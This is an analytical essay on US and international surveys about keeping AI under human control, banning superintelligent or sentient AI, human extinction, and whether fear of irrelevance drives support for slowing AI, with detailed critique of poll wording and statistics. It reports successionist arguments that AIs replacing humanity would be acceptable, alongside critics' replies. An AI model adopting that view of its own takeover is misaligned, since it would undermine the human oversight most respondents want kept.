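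## Who should run the future: human control, smarter-than-human AI and successors

Wanting humans to do certain jobs, wanting humans to decide the future and wanting the human species to last are three different attitudes. A country could, for example, reserve the jobs of priest, nurse and judge for humans and still let machines set its budget and write its laws.

### What 80% of voters chose

The Future of Life Institute's *Americans Overwhelmingly Support Pro-Human Principles on AI* (2026) reports an online survey of 1,004 likely voters about the ideas in the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which opposes replacing people as creators, caregivers and decision-makers. The institute ran the survey on February 19 and 20, 2026, and asked voters to choose between two visions.

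Respondents preferred a vision of AI under human control to one of fast, lightly regulated progress by 80% to 10%. In the first vision, AI serves people and does not replace them, humans stay in charge, and society prevents concentrations of power. Children and relationships are protected, privacy rights are strong, and companies are accountable for the harm they cause. In the second, AI advances quickly, governments avoid heavy rules, safety comes mainly from engineering and real-world testing, and markets decide what works.

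The question can't show that voters reject a "race to replace" people, as the institute concluded, because the losing vision, as the institute summarizes it, doesn't mention replacing anyone. A mother who would happily give up her job to AI but wants chatbots kept away from her son would choose the winning vision, and so would a man who cares only about being able to sue.

The institute also asked about some parts of the vision separately, again with an opposing statement for each.

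| Position | Chose it (%) | Chose the opposing view (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AI stays under human control | 77 | 11 |
| AI doesn't replace meaningful relationships, and children get extra protection | 73 | 15 |
| AI companies are responsible for harm | 72 | 15 |
| Society prevents AI monopolies | 69 | 16 |

The items on control, liability and monopoly each got about 70% support or more without mentioning replacement. The full vision might therefore have got close to 80% even if no voter had cared about being replaced.

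The poll's best evidence of a relevance preference is that 72 percent agreed that AI should not supplant the relationships that give life meaning. Concern about lost income can't explain that answer. But the wording encourages agreement, because few people would say they want a machine to replace something that gives their life meaning.

The weighted poll's margin of error is 4.7 points, compared with 3.1 for a simple random sample of the same size, so it is about as precise as a random sample of 435 people. That is easily enough for a result of 80% to 10%. The institute also gave less weight to people who failed attention checks, some of which asked about fictional politicians. This should have reduced the influence of respondents who agree with everything. The poll's weakness is its questions, which came from an organization that campaigns for the position most respondents took.

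The same goes for its question on superintelligence. Sixty-nine percent agreed with prohibiting it until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it, and 9% disagreed. The wording closely follows the institute's own petition, quoted in Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. Many of those who agreed may be content with a milder policy, since support for a temporary ban fell sharply in the AI Policy Institute's poll when voters could choose safety standards instead.

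### Control as protection and control for its own sake

People may want control of AI to protect themselves if something goes wrong, or they may want it for its own sake, as a nation may want independence even if its foreign rulers govern better than it would.

Most survey questions about control combine self-government and protection. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 77% chose a statement in which people decide what to delegate to AI, which is a form of self-government, and can stop the systems when necessary, which is protection. The survey's other questions focused more on protection. For example, 83% agreed that operators must be able to shut powerful systems down promptly. AP-NORC found that about eight in ten adults gave human control a high priority, but didn't ask why they wanted it.

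Verasight's *People worry AI could dominate humans* (2025) reports that 69% of 1,509 US adults were at least somewhat concerned about AI dominating humans, including 41% who were very or extremely concerned. Respondents could have taken "dominating" to mean anything from attacks by robot soldiers to a computer peacefully making all the decisions.

People have reason to want control for their own protection, because they don't trust AI companies to keep it for them. According to *Public opinion on AI safety*, which summarizes surveys from 2023, 27% of US adults trusted the creators of an AI to maintain control of its current and future versions, and 23% trusted AI companies to put safety ahead of profits.

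Some people would give up human control if they disliked the humans in charge. Rasmussen Reports' *41% of young voters say they'd give AI government power* (2025) describes a poll of likely voters aged 18 to 39 on a proposal to take power from most human lawmakers and let an advanced AI control the majority of public policy decisions. Forty-one percent supported the proposal, including 21% who strongly supported it, and 49% opposed it.

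This is far from the 77% to 11% result for human control, and the difference in age can't easily account for the whole gap. The Future of Life Institute asked about humans in general, whereas Rasmussen's question would have made many people think of Congress. A voter who considers politicians corrupt might want AI in charge as protection from them. Some of the 41% may have been expressing disgust with politicians rather than endorsing the plan. Rasmussen's partner in the survey was also a center at the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank. Even so, a large minority of young voters apparently judge human government by its results. The 49% who objected may have been judging by results too, since Rasmussen didn't ask them to assume that the AI would govern well.

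People are also reluctant to give AI political power even when they assume it has feelings. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) surveyed 825 US adults and 582 AI researchers in May 2024 for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*. They asked what rights and duties an AI should have if respondents were confident it had subjective experience, meaning it could perceive and feel things from its own point of view. Strong majorities in both groups said it should have responsibilities, such as honesty and accountability for its actions. Autonomy and political rights such as voting were among the least popular ideas in both groups.

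People evidently don't think that having feelings entitles an AI to a say in how society runs. They may want humans to keep that privilege, or they may fear how the AI would vote, since 59% of the public thought AI with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than AI without it.

The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) made the clearest attempt to measure objections to AI that benefits can't overcome. In its July 2026 results, 49.5% of Americans disagreed that creating AI would be wrong regardless of the potential benefits, and 46.2% disagreed that humanity should not have the power to create it. Unconditional opposition could still be common, but these figures don't separate the people who agreed from those who took no side. About two thirds also agreed that using AI in science and technology would "allow humanity to push beyond its current limits", a hope that is easy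 to overlook in polls about replacement.

### Bans on smarter-than-human and sentient AI

The nonprofit Sentience Institute has asked Americans about more advanced AI since 2021 in its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. In a 2023 supplement, 63% supported a ban on developing artificial general intelligence smarter than humans, and 64% supported a global ban on data centers large enough to train such systems. The development ban had no stated end, unlike the Future of Life Institute's prohibition.

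The supplement was new in 2023, so there is no 2021 figure to compare with its 63%. The main survey has asked about sentient AI, meaning AI that can have experiences such as pleasure and pain, since 2021. Support for banning its development was 58% in 2021 and 62% in 2023. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026) report 66% for late 2024 in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*. The institute collected more data in 2025, according to *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026), which does not include the results.

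These percentages are probably too high, because people tend to agree with whatever a survey proposes. In the supplement, 71% said they supported government regulation that slows AI development when the institute asked whether they supported it, but 37% said they opposed it when the institute asked whether they opposed it. The two figures add up to 108%, so at least 8% of people seem to have been ready to agree with either version, which leaves at most 63% who really supported the regulation. If the same share agreed automatically with the ban on smarter-than-human AI, real support for it was at most 55%.

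Survey results also depend on where respondents are recruited. In 2024 the institute gave the same survey to 1,099 adults from several large online panels, chosen to match the census on six traits, and to 1,510 from Prolific. Support for banning sentient AI was 66% in the panel sample and 57% in the Prolific sample. The Prolific respondents were more educated, more liberal and less religious, and 64% of them had talked with a robot or AI, compared with 29% of the panel sample. Pauketat and her colleagues couldn't reliably explain the gap with any of the traits they measured. Experiments on Prolific may therefore understate how much the general public wants restrictions, even after researchers adjust for age and education.

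The wording of the question and its answer options may matter even more. In Dreksler and colleagues' survey, also from 2024, 31% of the public agreed that governments should ban AI with subjective experience, and 41% disagreed. Respondents could also choose a middle answer or "I don't know", whereas the AIMS percentages leave out people who had no opinion. More of the public, 41%, agreed that developers should never choose to build such AI, as did 17% of AI researchers. Support among Americans for a ban on AI that can feel ranged from 31% to 66% depending on the survey, so it would be unwise to rely on the exact figure for smarter-than-human AI.

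It is unclear whether people who want these bans would mind being overtaken by AI if they were sure it was safe. The Sentience Institute suggested that they may be responding to threats to human distinctiveness, or may simply prefer the status quo, but it didn't test either idea. Some of its other results complicate the first explanation, since 71% supported a global ban on AI-enhanced humans, 72% supported a ban on robot-human hybrids, and 59% opposed uploading human minds to computers.

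Respondents were at least as hostile to AI-enhanced humans as to smarter-than-human AI. People who mainly feared being left behind might be more open to enhancement, since it could help humans keep up with machines. Respondents may value humans as they are now, which would be a concern about human distinctiveness after all, or they may distrust anything that sounds like science fiction. The institute didn't define an "AI-enhanced human", and it presumed that respondents weren't thinking of devices like hearing aids.

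### Twelve possible futures

Letting people compare whole futures is a better way to find out what they value. The physicist Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, described 12 futures in his 2017 book *Life 3.0* and invited people to choose among them online. *Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017) also asked whether people wanted superintelligence at all and who should control it.

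Several of Tegmark's futures separate human control from human welfare. In "benevolent dictator", an AI openly runs society and most people are happy with that. In "enslaved god", humans confine a superintelligent AI and use it for good or ill. Someone who prefers the first to the second doesn't need humans to be in control for its own sake. In "protector god", the AI looks after people but hides well enough that they still feel in charge, which might satisfy someone who wants the feeling of control more than control itself. In "descendants", AIs replace humans but give them a graceful exit, and people see the AIs as parents see children who have surpassed them.

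The survey's 12 futures suit the question well, but its sample doesn't, because respondents selected themselves. All 14,866 responses recorded when the published page was last updated came from people who found the survey and decided to take part. If 10% of the public wanted superintelligence and were nine times as likely as everyone else to fill in a survey about it, they would make up half the respondents. A larger sample recruited the same way wouldn't correct that error. The ranking of the 12 futures has the same problem, and we can't be sure in which direction it is biased. Visitors to the institute's website may be unusually keen on technology or unusually worried about AI, and quite a few are probably both.

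### People who would welcome successors

Some technologists see something like Tegmark's "descendants" as a goal. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) calls them AI successionists. They think AI could become humanity's rightful heir, and that people should be willing to hand it the world even if humans go extinct.

They argue that consciousness and the good experiences it makes possible are what matter morally, and that biology is just one way of producing them. On this view, if AI could have richer experiences than humans and spread them further, insisting on human survival would be a prejudice in favor of one's own species. Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, made this case at a symposium in New York in September 2025. He compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that now carries it, and asked whether humanity was the best carrier.

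In 2015, Google co-founder Larry Page reportedly accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" for not wanting digital minds to take over. Guillaume Verdon, the physicist who founded effective accelerationism, has written that the movement "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". A researcher at a major AI company told Vox that it would be all right if humans didn't survive, because AI has learned from human writing and the human spirit would live on in it.

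Other people at the symposium wanted something less drastic. Transhumanists hope to preserve some version of humanity by improving humans with technology, while posthumanists want humans to give rise to descendants that are no longer human.

People can easily overestimate how common the successionist view is. Vox reports that people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended the event, but their attendance doesn't show that they agreed with the view. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, went to argue that AI should remain a tool. Investors who praise effective accelerationism may like its enthusiasm for speed and ignore its views on extinction. Landymore, in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, reports on an essay by David A. Price, who calls people in this camp "cheerful apocalyptics". The word "secretly" in the headline seems inaccurate, since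 these people give speeches about their views.

Sigal Samuel, who wrote the Vox article, objects that things have value only to someone, not from a cosmic vantage point, and that humans are valuable to themselves. A commenter under *Alignment and succession*, a post critical of successionism, argued that anyone who wants a more objective standard has to say what makes a life valuable, and must then allow that something other than a human might have more of that quality.

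### How bad people think extinction would be

Successionists ask people to accept human extinction in some circumstances, and psychologists have tested how ordinary people judge extinction. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) found that 78% of 183 Americans called it bad. They then adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit to find out why people thought it was bad.

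Participants compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. A large majority ranked them in that order, from best to worst. The researchers then asked this group whether the step from no deaths to 80% was worse than the step from 80% to 100%. Far more people die in the first step, but only the second ends the human species, so anyone who chose the second considered extinction uniquely bad.

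Other participants saw one of four variations: the victims were zebras, the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them, the researchers added a reminder about humanity's long-term future, or survivors and their descendants would enjoy a very long future without war, crime or sadness.

| Version | Found extinction uniquely bad, UK (%) | US (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 23 | 19 |
| Zebras | 44 | 35 |
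| Sterility | 47 | 29 |
| Reminder of the long term | 50 | 39 |
| Happy future | 77 | 67 |

In the basic version, most people seem to have been thinking about the victims. The sterility version is the most relevant to replacement because the species dies out without anyone being killed. More people thought extinction was uniquely bad in that version, though the increase in the American sample could be due to chance. Most participants in both countries still thought the first 80% was the bigger loss. The survival of the species doesn't appear to be most people's main concern unless someone draws their attention to what it would make possible.

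The prospect of a happy future changed most people's minds, but the future described was a human one. Schubert and his colleagues told participants that if everyone died, all human knowledge and culture would be lost forever. Participants may have been responding to the loss of the happiness, the culture or the humans. The researchers didn't include a version in which contented AIs carried on human culture, which would have separated these possibilities.

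In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked three small samples whether human extinction within about a century would be good, bad or neither. In the United States and China, 66% to 70% said bad, 21% to 27% said neither, and 7% to 9% said good. People who said good shouldn't be counted as successionists, since they might welcome extinction for the sake of animals or the climate.

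American participants' strongest reasons for calling extinction bad were the loss of all human progress, the duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who died. On average they considered it bad even if nobody suffered. But people would still die in a painless extinction, so this doesn't show that participants would object to humanity fading out over several generations while AI took over.

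Few people treat human extinction as an urgent problem. When Coleman and his colleagues asked about it on its own, 63% of Americans agreed that reducing the risk should be society's highest priority. Another group ranked it sixth among eight issues, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The typical American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, but said the chance would have to be 30% for extinction to become the top priority. In an experiment, the researchers got people to lower that threshold from 20% to 9.5%, but their priorities didn't change.

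Voters respond to AI in much the same way. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters by the magazine The Argument. In the poll, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. Most of those who thought extinction likely therefore ranked other issues higher. The title's "don't care" is too strong, since a person can care about AI and still worry more about rent.

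### Does the case for delay depend on preferring humans?

Matthew Barnett co-founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work. He argues that a preference for the human species underlies the usual moral case for delaying AI. He is addressing effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.

Their argument, as he describes it, begins with the size of the future. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has estimated that it could contain at least 10<sup>16</sup> human lives. If so, cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million would save

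10<sup>16</sup> × 10<sup>−6</sup> = 10<sup>10</sup>

lives on average, which is more than everyone now alive. Getting the benefits of new technology a few years sooner is worth little by comparison. AI might cause extinction, and a delay would give researchers time to make it safer, so a delay is justified.

Barnett replies that this works for an asteroid, which could leave no civilization behind, but not for AIs, which could build one after killing or displacing everyone. If those AIs had experiences or preferences of their own, their civilization could contain as much of value as a human one. Utilitarians, who judge outcomes by total well-being, aren't supposed to care which species has it. Barnett concludes that people who treat an AI takeover as the loss of the whole future do so out of attachment to the human species. He agrees that a takeover would be terrible for the people it killed,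 but says that they also have a lot to lose from delaying AI.

He illustrates this with a ten-year pause that cuts the risk of extinction from 2% to 1%. About 68 million people would die in each of those years. If AI could have saved them all, 680 million people, or 8.3% of the world's population, would die because of the pause. The lower extinction risk would save 1% of the population on average, about 82 million people.

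The result depends heavily on the assumptions. On Barnett's figures, a pause benefits people now alive only if it reduces the risk by more than about 0.8 percentage points a year. One critic accepted roughly that threshold for anyone who gives no weight to future lives, but expected a pause to reduce the risk by more. The threshold is lower if AI is less good at medicine than Barnett supposes. If AI prevented a quarter of all deaths, a reduction of 0.2 points a year would be enough.

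The calculation doesn't describe how the public thinks, either. Older people have the most to gain from a quick cure for aging, but they were among the strongest supporters of a pause in the 2023 Rethink Priorities poll.

Critics have three main replies to the charge of prejudice. The first is that AIs may have no experiences, in which case a civilization of them would be worth nothing in itself. Barnett answers that many effective altruists think consciousness depends on how a system processes information, which would allow AIs to be conscious. He adds that nobody has shown an AI civilization would be worse than ours. But uncertainty on this point is a reason for caution, since a takeover would be harder to reverse than a delay.

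Another reply is that AIs would probably want different things than humans do, so by human standards they would make a worse world. Barnett points out that every generation dies and leaves the world to others who don't share all its values. His critics say that children inherit most of their parents' values through genes and upbringing, and that AIs would be much less similar. Barnett replies that AIs will learn from human data, so they won't be entirely unlike us. The disagreement is partly about how closely the values of future AIs will resemble ours, which nobody knows yet.

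The simplest reply is to admit the preference for humans and defend it. One critic said that he valued the continuation of human civilization over an AI civilization that had killed everyone, and saw no need to justify this on utilitarian grounds. Another argued that people alive today have inherited obligations from earlier generations and owe something to later ones, so they have no right to give away later generations' influence over the future. This second argument expresses a preference for keeping humans relevant, on behalf of people who haven't been born, and it doesn't depend on the AIs being dangerous.

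Barnett doubts that most people care much about the species in the abstract. He imagines a choice between two futures. In one, everyone alive gets another 100 years in a utopia, then dies painlessly, and sentient aliens take over the world. In the other, everyone gets two hellish years and a painful death, and a new set of humans replaces them. He suspects that most people would choose the first. They probably would, but the first future also gives them 98 more years of life and spares them a painful death. To test whether people care who comes next, both futures would have to give them the same long, happy life and differ only in the successors.

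## Whether the wish to stay relevant raises support for a slowdown

Most polls on AI, like Matthew Barnett's choice between two futures, combine several concerns. A world that no longer needs people might also leave them poor or in danger, and someone who wants a slowdown could be objecting to any of the three. To show that the wish to stay relevant raises support for a slowdown, researchers would have to find support that fear of harm and lost income can't explain.

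No published study seems to have directly tested whether the wish to stay relevant raises support for slowing AI development. Researchers have instead asked people to rate reasons for not developing AI, looked for worries that correlate with support for slowing it, and had people choose which of two algorithms to ban.

### Reasons chosen from a list

The full results of an autumn 2025 survey of 2,000 US adults, in the Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), only partly support the idea that people oppose AI because they don't want it to replace them. The evidence looks stronger in the institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), which lists "replacement" and "extinction" as the top reasons people gave for not developing advanced AI, and also mentions "enfeeblement" and concentration of power.

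Respondents read descriptions of two kinds of AI. Expert-level AI could pursue complex goals by itself and match human experts at many tasks, such as diagnosing patients, drafting contracts and teaching university courses. Superhuman AI would far exceed the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Respondents then rated six risks of each kind as good or bad reasons not to develop it.

| Risk of expert-level AI | Good reason (%) | Risk of superhuman AI | Good reason (%) |
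|---|---|---|---|
| Pursuing its goals in harmful ways | 64 | Extinction of humanity | 66 |
| Concentration of wealth and power | 63 | AI becoming impossible to control | 66 |
| AI systems coordinating without humans | 63 | Replacing human decision-making | 65 |
| Military surveillance and automated weapons | 61 | Concentration of power in its creators | 65 |
| Mass unemployment | 61 | Improving beyond human intervention | 64 |
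| Improving without human permission | 59 | Transformation of society and values | 61 |

"Replacement" presumably refers to the item on human decision-making, because no other label mentions replacing anyone. That item is about who decides the future, and people may want humans to decide because they think it is safer. No label mentions enfeeblement, purpose, usefulness or respect. Mass unemployment, which would deprive people of both income and usefulness, ranked in the lower half of its list.

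The rankings also mean little, because only five points separate the highest and lowest scores in each list and the margin of error for a single figure is 2.2 points. Some respondents may have misunderstood the scale, since 23% called the possible extinction of humanity a *bad* reason not to develop superhuman AI. Some of them probably thought extinction too unlikely to count, but others may have meant that extinction itself would be bad.

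The institute also sorted respondents by how much they knew about what current AI can do. In the least informed group, between 48% and 52% called each superhuman risk a good reason, whether the risk was extinction or a change in society's values. The best informed group, about 480 people or roughly a quarter of the sample, distinguished more between the risks. In that group, 79% chose extinction, 77% loss of control and 75% the replacement of human decision-making, though differences this small could be due to chance.

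A person can see good reasons both for and against the same technology. Most respondents (83%) said curing diseases was a good reason to develop expert-level AI, a higher share than any risk received. For eliminating dangerous jobs, a kind of replacement that people welcome, the share was 65%.

Respondents could only endorse the reasons on the list, and the institute chose reasons that match its campaign. About half of the 12 risks concern AI escaping human control. The institute released the poll together with its call for a prohibition on superintelligence, as Hardin announced. If the list had included "people would have nothing useful to do", the poll might have shown whether that troubled respondents as much as extinction did. But the other scores were so close together that this one would probably also have been about 60%.

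### "Never" and "not until it is safe"

The survey's answer options give a better clue to motive. Respondents could say that a kind of AI should never be developed, or that developers should wait until it is confirmed to be safe and controllable. People who choose "never" oppose it unconditionally, at least according to their answer. Hardin's press release blurred this difference by reporting that 64% wanted superintelligence to wait until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Transformer, whose publisher receives donations from the institute, reported the split correctly.

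| View | Expert-level AI (%) | Superhuman AI (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Never develop it | 17 | 30 |
| Only once it is controllable and safe | 40 | 34 |
| Total | 57 | 64 |

About 30% of the opposition to expert-level AI is unconditional (17 of 57 points), compared with about 47% of the opposition to superhuman AI (30 of 64 points).

Judging from these answers, the share of opponents of expert-level AI who want to stay relevant could be anything from none to all of them, so 30% is not a reliable upper limit. Someone who says "never" may object only on safety grounds, believing that nobody could ever prove such a system safe. Respondents who say "not until it is safe" may still not want AI to take over their work once it is proven safe, but the institute didn't ask them about that.

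The rise from 17% to 30% is slightly more informative. Expert-level AI, as the institute described it, could already do the work of doctors, lawyers and lecturers, so it would threaten people's usefulness almost as much as superhuman AI would. People who said "never" only to superhuman AI were probably worried about something else, such as losing control of it or no longer being the most intelligent beings. They may also have seen less to gain from it. Only 58% thought ending disease, aging and death was a good reason to develop superhuman AI, while 83% said the same of curing diseases with expert-level AI.

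Other polls suggest that people favor conditions on AI development whenever pollsters offer them. In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll, voters preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78% to 14%, and majorities wanted companies to build the most powerful systems only if people could shut them down and keep them under control. Like support for a pause, these answers could reflect a wish to stay relevant or other motives.

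A pollster could also ask the "never" group whether they think anyone could prove the technology safe, and ask the other group to suppose that someone had. Friis and Riley did something similar when they looked for principled resistance to AI in individual jobs, but they asked about using AI, not about how fast to develop it.

### What goes along with wanting AI to slow down

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) examines which traits and opinions predict support for slowing AI. It uses the Sentience Institute's 2023 survey of 1,099 Americans, in which 63% supported a ban on smarter-than-human AI.

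Two scales measured support for slowing AI development and support for bans. Each averaged respondents' ratings of three statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The slowdown scale covered support for public campaigns to slow AI development, support for government regulation that slows it, and opposition to such regulation (reverse-scored). The ban scale covered bans on smarter-than-human AI, on data centers large enough to train it, and on sentient AI. The averages were 4.79 for slowing AI and 4.71 for bans, both a little above the midpoint of 4.

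Bullock and colleagues then estimated how each predictor related to the two scales while holding the other predictors constant. A value of 0.5 means people one standard deviation higher on the predictor scored half a standard deviation higher on the scale.

| Predictor | Slowing AI | Banning advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Trust in AI technologies | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in government | 0.16 | 0.12 |
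| Trust in AI companies | −0.14 | 0.05 (could be chance) |
| Age | 0.09 | 0.08 |

Perceived risk was by far the strongest predictor of support for slowing AI. Demographic traits and exposure to AI together explained only 8% of the variation in support. Adding the three kinds of trust raised this to 28%, and adding perceived risk raised it to 46%.

None of the predictors covered relevance or jobs, but the measure of perceived risk could have picked up some fear of becoming irrelevant. It averaged agreement with four statements: that AI is likely to cause human extinction, and that robots or AIs may be harmful to the respondent, to people in the United States and to future generations. Agreement averaged 3.86 for extinction, just below the midpoint, and 5.07 for harm to future generations, so the typical respondent had some harm in mind other than extinction. That harm could have been an accident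 or a war, but a grandmother who expected her grandchildren to have nothing worthwhile to do could also have agreed. Bullock and colleagues believe the measure was mostly about safety, which is plausible but can't be checked from the answers.

Other motives could also explain some of the variation that the predictors didn't. Part of that variation is noise, because people answer carelessly or read the same statement differently. Cronbach's alpha, a rough estimate of how much of a scale's variation is not noise, was 0.77 for the slowdown scale. Subtracting the 46% that the predictors explained leaves about 31% of the variation that neither the predictors nor noise explains. The same calculation for the ban scale gives 33%. A relevance preference could account for part of this, but so could worry about the electricity that data centers use.

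The link with perceived risk may be overstated. All four risk statements and all three ban statements are worded in the same direction, so a person who agrees with everything scores high on both scales. The slowdown scale has a reversed statement, which offsets some of this effect, and perceived risk predicted it less well (0.49 compared with 0.59). Bullock and colleagues also caution that they couldn't test causation. People who already dislike AI may call it risky for that reason.

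Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, came closer to measuring the wish to stay relevant. In May 2024 they asked 1,330 US adults how much eight possible outcomes of AI concerned them. One was AI threatening the job of someone who trained for a profession and finds it satisfying. But they combined this item into a single score with the other seven, which included scam calls, faked election photos and kindergarten robots that look like kittens. They examined what explained that score and didn't test whether it explained support for developing AI. Their data could be used to check whether people who worried about the loss of a satisfying job were less supportive, with the other seven concerns held constant.

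One of their results does bear on conditional opposition. People who agreed more strongly that scientists should understand all the potential problems before releasing more AI were only slightly less supportive of developing it. Each extra point of agreement went with 0.07 points less support on a seven-point scale. Most people who want caution apparently don't see it as opposition to AI development.

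### Job worry and the pace of AI

In the Economist/YouGov (2026) poll of May 9 to 11, 71% of the 1,549 respondents said AI was moving too fast. When asked about AI replacing jobs that they and their families depend on, 25% were very worried, 26% somewhat worried, 25% slightly worried and 24% not worried at all.

YouGov's *Most Americans say artificial intelligence (AI) development moving too fast* (2026) compares people's worry about jobs with their outlook on AI's long-term effect on society. Of those who were very worried about jobs, 74% were pessimistic, compared with 48% of those somewhat or slightly worried and 35% of those not worried at all. The published analysis doesn't compare job worry with views on the pace of AI development.

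On these figures, worry about jobs could explain at most about a third of the pessimism. If it caused the whole difference between the groups and everyone stopped worrying, pessimism would fall from 51% of all adults to 35%, the level among people who don't worry now. This limit applies to pessimism and not to the wish for a slowdown, though the two probably overlap a lot.

Some of the remaining pessimism could come from a wish to stay relevant. The 36% of poll respondents who thought AI was likely to create economic gains that benefit everyone resemble the well-paid objector, yet only 55% of them were optimistic about its long-term effects. The other 45% were pessimistic or unsure, perhaps because they were thinking of what people would lose besides income or because they feared an accident.

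Differences by age complicate the link between worrying about jobs and thinking AI is moving too fast. Sixty percent of adults under 30 were somewhat or very worried about the jobs their families depend on, a higher share than among older adults. But only 64% of adults under 30 said AI was moving too fast, compared with 79% of people aged 65 and over.

Retired people have no job to lose, so something other than their own wages must explain why they want AI to slow down. They may worry about their children's wages or find the technology hard to follow. Job worry may also raise support for a slowdown within each age group, with older people having other reasons that more than offset their lower worry about jobs. YouGov could check this by comparing answers about job worry and a slowdown within each age group. The age pattern may also partly result from YouGov's use of an opt-in panel.

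### People who worry about one thing worry about most things

Even if a survey did find that people who fear becoming useless want slower AI, the result could easily be misleading. For *What concerns people about AI?*, a study for the website Clearer Thinking, Travis M. asked 403 Americans in October 2025 how concerned they were about 16 things. Jobs ranked fourth, after misinformation, scams and authoritarian control. The list also included superintelligence and ceding more and more control to AI, but it had no item about purpose or status.

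People who were concerned about one item tended to be concerned about the rest, even when the items had little to do with each other. Every pair of concerns was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.48. A factor analysis, used to identify a few hidden traits behind many answers, found a single dominant factor accounting for about half the variation. Travis M. interprets this factor as a person's overall level of concern about AI. It may also partly reflect a habit of choosing high or low numbers on any scale.

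If overall concern makes people want slower AI, every specific worry will appear to do so too. This is called confounding. Suppose that overall concern is the only reason the 16 worries go together. Each worry would then have a correlation of about √0.48, or 0.69, with overall concern. Suppose also that overall concern has a correlation of 0.6 with support for a slowdown, which is what Bullock and colleagues found for perceived risk. Then a worry that had no effect of its own would still have a correlation of

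0.69 × 0.6 ≈ 0.42

with support for a slowdown. A researcher who measured only the fear of being useless could find this and announce that it drives support for slower AI. The fear of AI plagiarizing artists would look just as powerful.

Researchers usually address this by holding other worries constant, but how well that works depends on how many of those worries they measure. We calculated the figures below using the same assumptions and partial correlation formula that we applied to the robot experiment.

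| Held constant | Correlation that remains |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.42 |
| One other worry | 0.27 |
| The average of 15 other worries | 0.05 |

One survey question is a poor measure of someone's overall concern, so controlling for a single worry leaves most of the false link between wanting to stay relevant and supporting a slowdown. The average of 15 worries is a much better measure because the quirks of individual questions cancel out. A survey that controls for only one question about safety and one about income therefore couldn't show that the wish to stay relevant raises support for a slowdown.

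Controlling for people's other worries about AI could hide how the fear of being useless affects support for a slowdown, because that fear may cause the other worries. Someone who hates the thought of being unnecessary may come to dislike everything about AI, including its spam and its effect on elections. A survey taken at one moment can't show whether the fear caused the other worries or resulted from them.

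Many researchers combine the different motives before analysing them. The AI-risk score in *Beyond Killer Robots* averages answers about unemployment, loss of control over people's lives, the manipulation of voters and threats to human existence. Averaging is a sensible way to measure general attitudes to AI, and the high correlations between the answers justify it statistically. But it makes it impossible to tell which of these concerns is associated with a policy view.

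In their robot experiment, Yogeeswaran and colleagues measured two of the motives separately, which researchers have rarely done, and found that worry about human uniqueness added almost nothing. This is evidence against one kind of relevance preference, but it comes from a single sample, collected years before chatbots became common.

### Choosing which algorithm to prohibit

An experiment avoids confounding because the researcher randomly assigns what each person sees. *Public Preferences for Governing AI Technology* (Ehret, 2022) reports a conjoint experiment run in 2019 with 932 people in Germany, the United Kingdom, Chile, China and India. Each participant saw five pairs of algorithms and chose which one in each pair the government should prohibit.

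The algorithms varied at random in seven ways: the risk of unemployment for people like the participant, whether the algorithm created new jobs, how it handled private data, how easy it was to understand, whether it discriminated, where it was used, and whether it made choices between humans and things. The table shows how many percentage points some of these features added to or subtracted from the chance that participants chose an algorithm as the one to prohibit.

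| Feature | Germany | UK | Chile | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk of unemployment | +15 | +11 | +11 | +7 | +7 |
| Creates new jobs | −13 | −14 | −9 | −13 | −7 |
| Collects data without consent | +22 | +14 | −3 | +9 | +8 |
| Discriminates | +17 | +10 | +9 | +4 | +2 |

The unemployment figure for India is for a "somewhat high" risk. The samples averaged fewer than 200 people per country, so several of the smaller effects could be due to chance, including those for data in Chile and for discrimination in China and India. The participants came from opt-in panels, and those in India were mostly young, urban, educated men.

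Job losses made people more willing to ban an algorithm, even with its other features held constant. Discrimination and misuse of data did too, and in Europe their effect was often larger. Ehret estimated that an algorithm with the worst ethical features had at least an average chance of being banned even if it created jobs and caused no unemployment, and that one with the best ethical features had no more than an average chance even if it caused unemployment and created no jobs.

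The results on job creation bear most on the wish to stay relevant. Ehret told participants that people like them might lose their jobs, while the new jobs would go to society as a whole. The promise of new jobs for others reduced support for prohibiting an algorithm by about as much as the personal risk raised it. Participants evidently cared about more than their own wages. They may have wanted other people to have an income, or been reassured that the economy would still need workers. The experiment included no scenario in which people lost their jobs but kept their pay, so we can't tell which.

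Whether the algorithm made choices between humans and things had no clear effect. We might expect it to matter if people strongly wanted humans to make the important decisions, but Ehret didn't include a version in which a human decided.

The experiment also can't show how fast people want AI to develop. Participants had to prohibit one algorithm in each pair, so everyone prohibited half of what they saw, regardless of their views on AI. Ehret also collected approval ratings for each algorithm, which showed much the same pattern, but approving of an algorithm is different from wanting faster progress.

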